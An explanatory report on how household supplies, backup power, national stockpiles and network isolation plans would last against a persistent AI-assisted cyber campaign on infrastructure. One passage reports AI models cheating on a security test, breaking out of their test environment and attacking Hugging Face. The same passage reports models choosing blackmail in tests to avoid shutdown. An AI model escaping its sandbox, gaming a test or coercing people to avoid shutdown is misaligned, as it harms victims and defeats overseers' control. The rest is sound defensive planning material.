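# How long emergency reserves and fallback plans last against a sustained AI-driven cyber campaign

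## What are preparedness buffers, and what makes a cyber campaign persistent?

A preparedness buffer keeps people supplied, or keeps a service running, for a limited time after normal supply or control fails. Examples are tinned food in a kitchen cupboard and diesel in a hospital's generator tank. Buffers work well for a storm or a burst water main, because the storm passes and a crew mends the pipe. A cyberattack may not end on its own, because attackers can keep it going. They can now hand much of the work to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task step by step with little supervision.

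An invented town of a few thousand people has about a week of food in its homes, a few days of generator fuel at its hospital, and water plant staff who can open valves and start pumps by hand. One Monday, attackers shut down the computers that run the local power network, and the food wholesaler loses the software it uses to plan deliveries. Little goes wrong for the first few days. The hospital runs on diesel, families eat the food they have at home, and the water plant's operators work double shifts. By Thursday the hospital needs a tanker of fuel, but the fuel supplier's ordering system has failed too. By the following Monday, the homes are nearly out of food and the attack is still going on, even though every buffer has lasted as long as its owners planned.

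The buffers also depend on one another. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) cites a 2018 US study of catastrophic power outages by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which noted that even a hospital with priority for power could fail if its water and wastewater systems stayed offline. In the invented town, the hospital's endurance therefore depends partly on the water operators. The council also found a poor understanding of how long different services could run without electricity, which makes any single figure for a town's endurance hard to defend.

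### Stocks, fallbacks and the machines behind them

The stated duration of a buffer is the number of hours, days or months that officials say it should last, which depends on an assumption about how fast people will use it. Days of cover is the size of the stock divided by the amount people use each day. A family that has 3.5 kilograms of rice and eats half a kilogram a day has seven days of cover. If two relatives move in because their own heating has failed, and the household now eats 700 grams a day, the same rice lasts five days, even though the stated duration in the government leaflet is still seven.

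Some buffers, such as fallbacks, have no stock to divide. A fallback is a prepared way to deliver a service without its usual digital systems. Examples include a shop assistant writing receipts while the till is down and the town's operators working the valves by hand. How long a fallback lasts depends mostly on how long its staff can keep working. Skinner notes that a long response to a cyber incident can exhaust staff and push routine work such as payroll onto manual methods, which also need staff.

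Fallbacks matter because computers run so much physical equipment. Engineers call these computers and controllers operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office machines that handle email and invoices. OT includes the controller that keeps a supermarket freezer cold and the programmable logic controllers that energy, water and farming businesses use to control pumps and monitor processes. In August, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were scouting out Siemens controllers of this type, using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*).

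One defence is isolation, which means deliberately disconnecting vital systems from the internet, office networks and suppliers while continuing to deliver the service. A café does this on a small scale when it unplugs its card machine and keeps serving for cash. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, describes the same aim for American infrastructure, where operators would cut outside connections and still deliver essential services for weeks or months. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, distinguishes isolation, the ability to disconnect and carry on, from physical separation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no switches, routers or other active equipment. A water plant that shares a router with its billing office cannot physically isolate itself until someone installs a second router.

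Disconnecting a network does not remove an intruder who is already inside. A foothold is hidden access that an attacker keeps for later use. Eviction means removing every foothold, because an attacker can return through any that remains. Defenders who cannot be sure of eviction can rebuild, which means replacing the compromised systems completely from copies known to be clean, as people do when they wipe an infected laptop and reinstall everything. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) tells operators to prepare for a rebuild because confidence in eviction may be low and attackers may have made the ordinary backups untrustworthy.

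### From incident to campaign

A campaign is a series of linked cyber operations with one purpose. A gang that spends a month breaking into houses on one street to steal car keys is running a campaign, whereas a single break-in is an incident. MITRE's *Campaign Schema*, part of a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, gives nearly the same definition, describing sets of activities over a specific period with shared characteristics and objectives. People sometimes call the separate attacks waves, according to STIX, a standard for exchanging threat data that Dewey summarises in *scoutTHREAT*.

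A cyber campaign is persistent when it lasts a long time and the attacker adapts to the defence. NIST's *advanced persistent threat*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes an adversary that extends its footholds, pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period and adapts to defenders' efforts to resist. Planning for natural disasters can leave adaptation out, since a flood does not change its route to get around new defences on purpose. AI agents already adapt in a modest way. NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice that Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2026, describes agents that search for weaknesses, choose their tools, evaluate the results and plan the next step. When a defence blocks them, they can switch to another known method. They exploited openings such as guessable passwords and known software flaws,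 so their adaptation is a quick search through familiar techniques, and an operator who has closed those openings is much harder to break into.

Attackers can keep access to a network for years without disrupting it. ComplexDiscovery's *The New Negligence Baseline* recounts a 2024 assessment by US agencies of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state. The agencies found that the group had kept access to American infrastructure networks for at least five years, in preparation for disruptive attacks. This access alone does not drain emergency reserves, but it lets the attackers choose when a disruption starts to drain them.

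Joshi (2026), in *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works*, argues on these grounds that leaders should stop treating attacks as isolated incidents. Joshi, a World Economic Forum official, grants that many intrusions are not part of a wider campaign. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, now also wants operators to plan for cyber conflict as well as incidents, and to assume that attackers may already have a foothold in their OT, according to a law firm's note to clients, Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

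### Continuous, repeated and timed disruption

A campaign can spread its disruption over time in three ways, and a stock of food or fuel behaves differently under each.

In one continuous disruption, supply stops and nothing refills the buffer, so you can calculate how long it will last from its size and the rate at which people use it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States, caused this kind of disruption. The Australian Signals Directorate records that a breach of the company's information technology led it to shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and that the east coast then had fuel shortages for a week. The attackers did not have to keep striking, because the company's uncertainty about its own systems was enough to keep the fuel from moving.

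Repeated strikes with pauses look milder because people can restock in between, but if refilling takes longer than the pause, each strike starts from a lower level than the one before. In October 2026 attackers spoiled the chilled and frozen goods of hundreds of French shops overnight by interfering with refrigeration controls. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) reported similar attacks on shops in Belgium, Luxembourg and Sweden three weeks later. In Belgium the attackers switched units to defrost mode, and in Sweden freezer settings went up to 50 degrees Celsius. Because these strikes destroyed the stock itself, a shop that had restocked during the pause had more to lose. The two waves used the same mechanism and software flaw, which suggests a single campaign, but investigators had not identified the attacker and a copycat could have used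 the same flaw.

An attacker who times strikes to coincide with restocking or repair needs fewer of them. Suppose the intruders in the invented town leave the fuel supplier alone until the hospital's tank is almost empty, then disable the ordering system on the morning of the delivery. A strike of a few hours now does what would otherwise have taken days of blocked deliveries. Attackers could also leave behind code that wrecks the power network again after engineers have spent a week reconnecting it. The Australian Signals Directorate allows for something close to this when it lists malicious actions that "trigger after isolation occurs" among the reasons to be able to rebuild. That is a planning assumption, which is weaker evidence than a recorded case. But the means exist, since years of quiet access like Volt Typhoon's would let an attacker wait for the right moment.

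### Who runs the campaign, and can anyone bargain with them?

States are the operators that infrastructure agencies discuss most. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that state-backed hackers are using AI to gain speed and scale. A state usually has political aims, and other governments can negotiate over those. NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026) mentions a conference that Switzerland hosted in September on mediation and preventive diplomacy in cyberspace, so diplomats at least take the possibility seriously. Negotiation is less likely to work in a war, where disruption may itself be the aim. The attacker then has no separate demand that the town's government could meet, and the campaign may last until the war is settled.

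Criminals simply want money, so they steal data or lock up systems with ransomware and offer to undo the damage for a fee. If the victim pays, the disruption may stop, but a gang that still has access can come back and demand more. Paying a ransom without removing the attackers may therefore leave a reserve to cover repeated disruptions instead of a continuous one.

An AI system acting on its own is the least familiar operator. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a security test broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The company went to the police before it knew who was responsible. The models were looking for material that would raise their score, so a ransom would have been irrelevant. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward,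 a cybersecurity professor, who rejects the word "rogue" because the agent had a task and cheated to complete it. If Woodward is right, victims of such an attack should look for whoever set the task and can switch the software off.

An AI system that resisted shutdown might make demands of its own. YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) reports that leading models chose blackmail in tests to avoid shutdown. But behaviour in a staged test is weak evidence about a real campaign, and it is unclear what would make such a system keep a bargain.

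Victims may not know which operator they face. No one had claimed responsibility for either wave of refrigeration attacks when The New Indian Express' *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (2026) was published, so the shops had nobody to negotiate with. The tools also do little to identify the attacker. The NCSC warns that anyone can obtain attack agents such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI online, and that the number of agents on offer has almost doubled since October 2026. In its first notice, the NCSC said that every AI-agent attack it knew of had succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, gave a fuller count three days later: five attacks, three of them on infrastructure operators, of which two succeeded.

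### The test for decisive time

A buffer is decisive if it gives defenders enough time to end or contain the attack. R, the time they need, must be shorter than B, the time the buffer lasts under attack. Otherwise the buffer only delays the shortage. The stated duration is a poor guide to B, because use may rise and the attackers may spoil the stock or block the next delivery.

An attack ends when the attacker stops for good or the defenders finish evicting them. Defenders contain an attack when they prevent it from interrupting supply, even if the attack has not ended. The Australian Signals Directorate says that well-placed isolation points can contain an attack and shorten the time needed to evict the attacker, and that isolation lets operators rebuild compromised systems safely. A fallback can therefore do more than stretch supplies. While the town's operators turn valves by hand, engineers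 can rebuild the controllers without cutting off the water. But the attack stays contained only if the operators can keep working by hand until the rebuild is finished.

If the rebuild takes ten days and the operators can keep up manual work for three weeks, the fallback keeps the water supply running until the rebuild is finished. If the power network also needs ten days, but the hospital has four days of diesel and no delivery expected, the diesel only delays the hospital's crisis by four days. One buffer can therefore last through an attack while another in the same town runs out. Because the hospital needs both water and power, it is in danger as soon as either buffer fails.

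R grows when many places need help at once. The Australian Signals Directorate expects operators in a crisis to compete for vendors, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. A town that could rebuild in ten days with a specialist on site may first have to wait ten days for one to arrive.

People also have to use the time they gain. The gap between the refrigeration attacks gave shops outside France three weeks to act on the warning from the first. Stephan Moelans, who runs the Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel, said most of its customers moved to a secure connection after the French attack, according to Zorz, though a thorough fix needs a software update and physical changes to the units. Other shops left their controllers exposed to the internet and lost stock in November. Many of those controllers were too old to patch. On 10 November the NCSC was still warning that operators had not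 put the recommended protections in place everywhere.

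## How long are household supplies, backup power and national stockpiles meant to last?

The official durations range from one hour for a home phone line in a power cut to ten months for some medicines in Finland's reserves. Planners usually set them by estimating when help or fresh supplies would arrive, and seldom by estimating how long a disruption could last. Each duration is therefore long enough only if a relief team, a repair crew or a ship from another supplier, for example, arrives on time. An attacker who can delay that arrival makes the duration too short without touching the stock.

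### What governments ask households to keep

In its *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), the European Commission promised guidelines to help people in every member state manage on their own for at least 72 hours. It justified the figure in one sentence, which describes the initial period of an extreme disruption as the most critical. That is a good reason to have supplies ready on the first day, but it would support 48 or 120 hours just as well. The Commission also writes in the introduction that "None of the major crises of the past years were isolated or short-lived", so it is unlikely to have expected most crises to end within 72 hours.

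The 72-hour figure looks like a minimum that many governments could accept. The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025) traces part of the strategy to Germany and the Nordic countries, which had already given people pamphlets and apps about what to do in a military attack or other national crisis. Euronews (2025) noted on the day of the launch that several member states also had their own household guidelines, covering different lengths of time.

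Denmark asks households to prepare for three days and explains its choice more fully. According to the Danish Emergency Management Agency's *Prepared for crises*, officials used the country's National Risk Assessment and considered how long realistic crises would last and how they would affect people. The agency lists cyberattacks among the possible causes. It expects the authorities to spend the three days stabilising the situation and helping the people who need it most, but it doesn't promise that shops will reopen after that. It also suggests a larger stock for anyone with the time, space and money, especially in remote places.

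Sweden's civil defence agency, MCF, asks households in *Basics of home preparedness* to plan for at least a week of water, food, heating and communication. The Swedish government adopted one week in a 2020 defence decision, and officials have said "at least one week" since 2024. MCF says that nobody can say exactly what happens after that, but that a week gives society time to gather its resources and do what it can about the crisis.

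Gathering resources might mean moving generators to pumping stations, rationing diesel and setting up water points in school car parks. The authorities can do all of this while the cause of the crisis persists, so Sweden's week of household supplies could be enough even in a long cyber campaign, provided the authorities set up substitutes faster than the attackers disable them. Most households would also have to cope alone in the meantime, because MCF warns that help will go first to those who need it most.

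Germany's federal civil protection office recommends ten days of food and drink. *Emergency Supply List*, an undated leaflet from the US federal disaster agency, FEMA, asks all Americans to keep enough to survive for at least three days. The US government's preparedness website, Ready.gov, has since moved to a vaguer "several days".

### Where the 72-hour figure came from

Nobody has settled who first chose 72 hours. Secord (2023), in *Revisiting the 72-hour rule*, a Canadian article for firefighters, attributes it to a federal government directive in the First World War, when national defence had first call on resources, but cites no document. An interviewee told The Daily Universe, Brigham Young University's student newspaper, that the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints created the term "72-hour kit" with the Red Cross. On that account, 72 hours was the time the Red Cross needed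 to bring people and supplies into an area. Both stories could be partly true, since the wartime rule and the later kit might have used the same number independently.

American advice during the Cold War covered a longer period. *In Time of Emergency*, a US civil defence handbook, told families in home fallout shelters to make their food and water last 14 days, probably because of how quickly fallout decays. Its radiation drops to about a tenth each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven, so after 343 hours, just over 14 days, it is about a thousandth of its level one hour after the blast. Families could wait without outside help because the danger faded on a known schedule, but a cyber campaign has no such schedule.

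The handbook's requirements were also modest. It set a minimum of one quart of drinking liquid per person per day, so a family of four needed 56 quarts, or 14 gallons, for two weeks. It estimated that a home hot water tank held 20 to 60 gallons. It also said that half the normal amount of food would usually be enough, except for growing children and pregnant women, so one week of ordinary groceries would last most people two weeks.

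By the 1980s, earthquake planners in California were using both periods. In *Reducing Losses from Earthquakes Through Personal Preparedness*, a report for the US Geological Survey, Kockelman (1984) recommended a booklet that listed food for a two-week emergency supply, with sample menus for the first 72 hours. He warned that state and federal aid takes days to organise, and that broken roads and railways would slow it further. He estimated that the subsequent recovery, including repairs to power, water and gas lines, would take one to 20 weeks.

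The shorter figure then became the standard advice. In 1989, after an earthquake struck the San Francisco area, the Los Angeles Times' *The Lessons of San Francisco* reported that some local officials worried about coordinating services after the "initial emergency period of 72 hours or so". Around the same time, FEMA's *Are You Ready?* told families to be self-sufficient for at least three days after most disasters, because local officials might be overwhelmed and emergency crews might not reach everyone right away. Canada later built a national campaign around the 72-hour figure. Pickering, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *The Promotion of ‘Grab Bags’ as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy*, describe its slogan, "72 Hours… Is Your Family Prepared?", and give the same reason, that emergency services may not reach everyone in time.

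Officials had a reason to keep the three-day figure even when they doubted it, because people already knew it. In Government Technology, an organiser of a 2005 preparedness campaign in King County, Washington, recalls asking FEMA and the American Red Cross whether the three-day message might change after Hurricane Katrina. Both said no, and the county went ahead with "Three Days, Three Ways" to avoid confusing people with competing advice. That was sensible public communication, but it means the figure's continued use is little evidence that three days is enough.

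*Citizen Preparedness for Disasters* (2012), a paper in a public health journal, argues that American advice on household preparedness rests largely on conventional wisdom. Agencies that specify what belongs in a kit usually rely on an expert panel and seldom on studies of what people needed in past disasters. The paper also warns that a three-day target may lead people to expect only a few days of hardship.

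After an earthquake, the rest of the country is intact and can send help, and the main obstacle is damaged roads. A cyberattack leaves the roads open and the water in the hot water tank, so in some ways it is easier on people waiting for help. But it can also affect those who would send the help. If the same software has failed at every fuel distributor in the region, the next town has no diesel to spare, and 72 hours is no longer a reasonable estimate of when relief will arrive.

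### How many households have the supplies?

Many households don't have even three days of supplies. In a 2009 FEMA survey cited in *Citizen Preparedness for Disasters*, 56% of Americans said they had set aside any supplies at home for a disaster, and 44% said they had a household emergency plan. The share with three full days of food and water must have been lower, since "any supplies" could mean just a torch and a little tinned food. People also tend to overstate how prepared they are when surveyed.

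Canadians gave similar answers a year later. Secord reports that in a 2010 survey for the Canadian government, 72% strongly agreed that a plan and kit were necessary for their family's safety, yet 60% had not bought or prepared a kit. More than 70% understood what "72-hour" referred to. Almost half thought that if a disaster struck, it would be over soon.

These surveys are more than 15 years old, and the war in Ukraine may have changed habits since, particularly in Europe. A 2024 EU poll cited by the European Commission measured how informed people felt, and found that 49% of Europeans did not feel well informed about the disaster risks they faced. The Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency's *Risk Communication with an EU added value* (2025), which drew on surveys and workshops with European governments, concluded that household preparedness remained underdeveloped in many countries. Some governments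 worried that advice about supplies would frighten people or look like an admission that the state was stepping back.

The shortfall affects more than the unprepared families. Danish and Swedish officials justify their durations partly on the grounds that prepared households free up help for others. In a town of 5,000 where 44% of people have set nothing aside, 2,200 residents may need food or water within the first day or two, when the authorities planned to be visiting the sick and the housebound. The American survey also suggests that households and authorities are each relying on the other. About 30% of respondents said they had not prepared because emergency responders would help them, and more than 60% expected responders to arrive within 72 hours of a major disaster.

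Stricter advice would still leave some households without enough supplies. Many low-income city residents lack the money and cupboard space for a full kit, according to research cited in the 2012 paper. MCF advises people who cannot store a week's supplies to start with a cheap battery radio, some extra long-life food and bottles of water, and to share more expensive items with neighbours.

It is also unclear how much difference the kits make. Pickering and colleagues reviewed 31 articles on them and found that 22 simply used ownership of a kit as a measure of preparedness. They found gaps in the evidence on whether kits reduce demand on essential services, which is the benefit Danish and Swedish officials are counting on. Stored food helps a hungry family, but nobody seems to have measured whether it frees enough ambulances and water tankers to shorten a crisis.

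### Backup power for phones, hospitals and water plants

Backup power usually runs out well before a household's food. Since 2018, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has expected phone companies to give customers who depend on a broadband-based landline a way to call the emergency services for at least one hour in a power cut. An hour is long enough to report a fire or a heart attack, but this minimum is adequate only if the electricity company soon restores the supply or the customer can find another phone.

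Mobile networks need power at thousands of separate masts. In 2007, after Hurricane Katrina cut off phone service along the Gulf Coast, the US communications regulator ordered larger phone companies to keep eight hours of backup power at mobile masts and 24 hours at their main exchanges. Wireless companies challenged the order in court, and it never took effect. Eight hours would only have covered the time a technician needs to drive out with a portable generator. With hundreds of masts down at once, there would not be enough technicians or generators for all of them.

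The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, asks each one to work out how it would sustain itself for up to 96 hours without outside support, based on its actual rate of consumption. It does not require 96 hours of fuel, so a hospital with two days of diesel can meet the standard if it plans to close some wards or move its patients elsewhere. Moving patients depends on a nearby hospital having power and spare beds, which is a safer assumption after a local fire than during an attack on the region's electricity.

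American water plants have no comparable national figure because standby power rules vary by state. Two neighbouring towns can have very different amounts of generator fuel. US agencies now want operators to be able to run essential services in isolation for weeks or months, far longer than any of these figures.

### National reserves of oil, grain and medicine

Governments count their reserves in months because they sized them for the loss of imports. The International Energy Agency, which oil-consuming countries founded after the 1973 oil embargo, requires members that import oil to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Governments expected to use that time to negotiate, find other suppliers and wait for tankers to cross the ocean.

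Ninety days of net imports can be much less than 90 days of use. For example, a country that uses 100 barrels of oil a day, producing 40 and importing 60, must hold 90 × 60, or 5,400 barrels. That stock lasts 90 days if only imports stop, but 54 days if domestic production stops too, because the country must then draw all 100 barrels a day from storage. A 2009 EU directive partly corrects for this by requiring the greater of 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption. In this example, 61 days of consumption is larger, at 6,100 barrels.

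Finland plans for longer interruptions because most of its trade crosses the Baltic Sea. In 2018 its government set a target of at least six months of grain, and the law requires drug companies and importers to hold three, six or ten months of important medicines, depending on the product. Yet the advice to households is to prepare for only three days. The Municipality of Vörå's *The 72h concept details the level of home preparedness* gives a long power cut as an example of what they might face. Grain from the national store has to pass through mills, bakeries, lorries and shops before it reaches households, so how long the country can last depends on those continuing to work.

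Switzerland, which is landlocked, requires companies to hold about four and a half months of petrol, diesel and heating oil, and roughly three to four months of staple foods. Swiss planners assume that trade will eventually resume or that buyers will find another route.

The Colonial Pipeline shutdown in 2021 showed how little these stocks help when the failure is inside the country. The US government then held more than 600 million barrels of crude oil in its Strategic Petroleum Reserve. More crude would not have helped drivers on the east coast, who were short of petrol because the pipeline that carried it had stopped.

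The table lists the main figures by length. Several come from rules or guidance issued on a particular date, and a few countries have raised theirs over the years.

| Supply | Stated duration | Who set it | Event in mind | Who or what should arrive by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK landline over broadband | At least 1 hour | Ofcom, 2018 | Power cut | Mains electricity |
| US mobile masts | 8 hours | US communications regulator, 2007 (never in force) | Hurricane | Mains electricity or a portable generator |
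| US telephone exchanges | 24 hours | Same order | Hurricane | Mains electricity or a fuel delivery |
| EU households | At least 72 hours | European Commission | Any extreme disruption | Emergency services |
| Danish households | 3 days | Danish Emergency Management Agency | Extreme weather, accident, sabotage or cyberattack | Authorities, once they have stabilised the situation |
| US households | At least 3 days | FEMA, undated leaflet | Any emergency | Emergency services |
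| US hospitals | Plan for up to 96 hours | Joint Commission | Loss of outside support | Suppliers, or transport to another hospital |
| Swedish households | At least 1 week | MCF | Crisis or war | Resources that society has gathered |
| German households | 10 days | Federal civil protection office | Disaster or supply failure | Authorities and reopened shops |
| Oil in importing countries | 90 days of net imports | International Energy Agency | Loss of imports | Tankers from other suppliers |
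| Swiss staple foods | About 3 to 4 months | Swiss government | Loss of imports | Resumed or rerouted trade |
| Swiss road fuel and heating oil | About 4.5 months | Swiss government | Loss of imports | Resumed or rerouted trade |
| Finnish grain | At least 6 months | Finnish government, 2018 | Loss of imports | Resumed trade or the next harvest |
| Finnish medicines | 3 to 10 months | Finnish law | Loss of imports | New shipments |

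### Why the durations do not add up

A reader might look at the table and conclude that a country with a week of food at home and 90 days of oil could hold out for about three months. It could not, because a service stops when the first thing it cannot do without runs out. If a service needs several inputs at the same time, and they last b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₙ, then the service lasts

B = min(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ).

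The rule applies to household food. The Danish Emergency Management Agency reminds people who store rice or pasta that they also need a way to boil water without mains electricity or gas. A family with seven days of rice and two days of camping gas has two days of hot meals. A 2016 German civil defence plan had a similar mismatch, asking households to store ten days of food but only five days of drinking water. Later advice asked for ten days of both.

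A country might hold 90 days of diesel in depots that use electric pumps to load lorries, with 72 hours of generator fuel at each depot. If attackers took down the power network and nobody refilled the generators, the pumps would stop after three days, with 87 days of diesel still in the tanks. Deliveries would stop on the same day even if the government had doubled its reserve to 180 days. One extra day of generator fuel at each depot would allow another day of deliveries.

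If someone fits a pipe from the main diesel tanks to the generators beside them, generator fuel is no longer the limit and the next shortest dependency takes its place. Suppose that is the mobile network, which carries delivery orders to the depots and has eight hours of battery power. When the network fails, staff could use printed lists of hospitals and petrol stations to keep sending lorries to the right places for another five days. The lists take over only after the batteries run out, so in this case the durations do add up, and the country with 90 days of diesel can keep delivering it for 128 hours, or a little over five days.

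When one supply replaces another, as the paper lists replaced the phone network, their durations add. When a service needs both at once, it lasts only as long as the shorter supply. Planners therefore have to know whether two supplies are substitutes or are needed together, and that can change during a crisis. Paper lists, for example, work well for a few days but become less useful as hospitals move patients and petrol stations run dry.

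How long a hospital's fuel lasts also depends on whether it refuels before the pumps fail. In the first version of the example, where the pumps fail after 72 hours, a hospital with four days of diesel and no other supplier would run out on day four if it waited until its tank was low to order more. A hospital with an identical tank that topped up just before the pumps stopped would last until day seven. This assumes that the attackers don't disrupt the delivery.

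The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, examined these connections in its 2018 study of catastrophic power outages. The study considered an outage that lasts weeks or months, covers several states and exhausts the usual arrangements for borrowing crews and equipment from neighbours. The council found that officials poorly understood how long services could run without power. This is a serious problem for the formula above, because a planner who does not know one of the values cannot find the smallest.

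The council recommended large regional exercises to trace how one failure leads to the next as backup supplies run out. A paper inventory can miss less obvious dependencies. A depot manager may list pumps, fuel and drivers but forget the electronic gate that lets the lorries in, or the online service that checks drivers' passes. Switching the power off for an afternoon would reveal the problem with the gate, but not a battery that fails on the second day or a generator that needs an oil change after a week of continuous running. The exercises therefore have to run long enough, or simulate enough time, for the backups themselves to fail.

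## How long can essential services run cut off from their networks?

Since October 2025, the Australian government has asked the companies that run its power, water and other essential services to be able to work for three months without outside networks. The American and Canadian governments have since set similar targets. Isolation doesn't use up stored supplies the way a power cut does, so a well-prepared utility might keep supplying people for as long as attackers kept trying to get in. But organisations that have lost their networks for weeks or months have usually delivered less than normal or sent their customers elsewhere.

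### Where the three-month target comes from

In the first version of *CI Fortify*, the Australian Signals Directorate said operators should aim to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely. Critical services are those that Australians need to survive, or that support national security and economic stability. For the rebuild, the agency advised operators to keep tested offline copies of their controllers' software and settings, and to store spare equipment where crews can reach it quickly. It acknowledged that operators "may initially struggle" to isolate their systems completely, depending on their networks, business processes and staffing.

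CISA published an American version on 5 May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, CISA modelled it on the Australian guidance but asked for safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months". A utility that could manage three weeks would meet the American wording but fall more than two months short of the Australian target. CISA also began assessing individual operators. Red Sky Alliance's *CI Fortify planning for global crisis* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said one aim was to understand how long they could operate without the services they depend on. CISA evidently lacked that figure for many operators when it set the goal.

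Through its Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation (CIREN) initiative, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks operators to prepare for up to three months of isolation. It also tells them to find their breaking points by working out how quickly a service would degrade as it ran short of people, power, fuel, water or supplies.

On 28 July 2026, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint technical advice under the title of the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*. It explains how to isolate a network in far more detail than the earlier versions, but it refers only to "an extended period" instead of giving a number of months. Australia has kept its own target of three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, published the same day.

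Neither the Australian nor the Canadian guidance gives a reason for the three-month figure, so Hutchison's answer is the closest thing to an official justification. Hutchison said a company might disconnect its billing system for a week or two without much harm, but three months would hurt, so the longer period forces managers to plan properly. It would also give them time to make more lasting arrangements if three months turned into six.

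Three months is therefore a planning figure that nobody appears to have based on how long an attack might last. The 90 days of oil that importing countries hold are meant to last until tankers arrive from elsewhere, but an isolated water company can't expect similar relief on day 91. If its engineers have not rebuilt the controllers and removed the intruders by then, the company must reconnect to a network it does not trust or keep operating by hand.

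### How an operator disconnects

The joint advice sets out six steps. At the invented town's water plant, for example, the staff first list the minimum systems the plant needs to deliver water, such as the pump controllers and the machine that doses chlorine. They then identify the customers who cannot do without water and set a daily amount to deliver to them.

Supplying only priority customers is harder for water than for electricity. A power company can often disconnect a shopping centre and keep a hospital running. Andersen told reporters that water systems are not built to favour particular customers in this way, according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*. A water plant may have to keep the whole town's mains under pressure to supply the hospital.

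Third, the staff put machines that are equally important and equally exposed in the same group, so the chlorine controller doesn't share a network segment with the office printer. Fourth, they record every connection that leaves the vital group, including the pump manufacturer's remote login and the mobile link to a reservoir outside town. For each connection, they note who owns it, what passes through it and how long the plant could manage without it.

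The fifth step, building the points at which staff can disconnect, takes the most time and money. Many control systems rely on office computers for small, easily overlooked services, such as checking passwords, looking up the addresses of other machines or setting the clock. If a controller gets its time from the internet, its clock will slowly drift once it is offline. Some common login systems reject a machine whose clock is more than five minutes wrong, so a plant could disconnect successfully and lock out its own engineers some weeks later. The agencies tell operators to build local replacements for these services inside the OT network.

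The last step is to write an isolation plan, keep a paper copy and test it. The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one or a few may miss a dependency the systems share. If the plant disconnects only its pumps, for example, they may still get the time from the chlorine controller, which remains online.

The plan should be graduated, so that staff cut the least useful connections first. The joint advice gives the example of a fictitious electricity transmission company with five stages:

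1. Stop employees at home from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop remote access from computers elsewhere on the company's premises.
3. Cut every link between the control systems and the office network.
4. Cut lower-priority links to the control systems of other power companies.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

Managers should decide in advance what would trigger each stage. Hutchison described complete isolation as probably the last measure, and the Canadian agency also calls it a last resort. A company that disconnects at every warning will tire its staff before the real attack, but if it waits for certainty, the intruder may already be on the same network as its controllers when it disconnects.

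Some operators cannot disconnect completely. A company with pumping stations spread over hundreds of kilometres may depend on a telephone company's lines to control them. The agencies advise such companies to treat those lines as hostile and use separate devices to encrypt everything that crosses them. Encryption stops an attacker from altering commands, but if the telephone company's own network fails, the pumping stations would need people on site. One such outage, at the large Australian phone company Telstra on 8 July 2026, interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains, according to iTnews.

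### What wears out during a long isolation

A disconnected system gets no security updates, so after three months it may have many known flaws. These matter little while attackers on the internet can't reach the system. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a consultant's post from December 2026, cites CISA as saying that attack tools built on AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but leave the tactics much the same. An operator who reconnects before patching would therefore expose old flaws to tools that can try them quickly. The Canadian agency advises operators to check for missing patches and hunt for intruders before they reconnect. The longer the isolation lasts, the more work this involves, so normal service may return some time after the danger has passed.

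Operators can still update an isolated system from a USB stick or another portable drive, but the drive can also carry malicious code. They usually scan each drive on a separate computer first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the scanning computer may also miss updates during isolation, and without them it will not detect the newest malicious code.

A rough calculation shows why the length of isolation matters. If each drive has a probability p of carrying an infection past the scanner, and staff bring in n drives, the probability of at least one infection is

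P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With one drive a day and a one-in-a-thousand risk per drive, P is about 1.4% after two weeks and 8.6% after 90 days. If attackers infect the files that operators are likely to carry in, and the risk rises to one in a hundred, P is about 13% after two weeks and 60% after 90 days. These risks are invented, and the formula assumes that they stay constant and independent, though p would probably rise as the scanner fell out of date. An operator can reduce P by bringing in fewer drives, but will then get fewer updates.

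Isolation also stops an outside security company from watching the network for signs of intrusion, and warnings about new attacks have to arrive by another route. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, could let the plant keep sending out readings while blocking incoming commands. The agencies recommend expert help with diodes, because a badly installed one can disrupt the equipment it protects.

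Staff also have to keep the system isolated. An engineer who can't fix a pump may connect a laptop to a phone's hotspot so that the manufacturer can inspect the problem remotely, which puts the plant back online. The joint advice is for operators to keep testing for accidental connections throughout the isolation.

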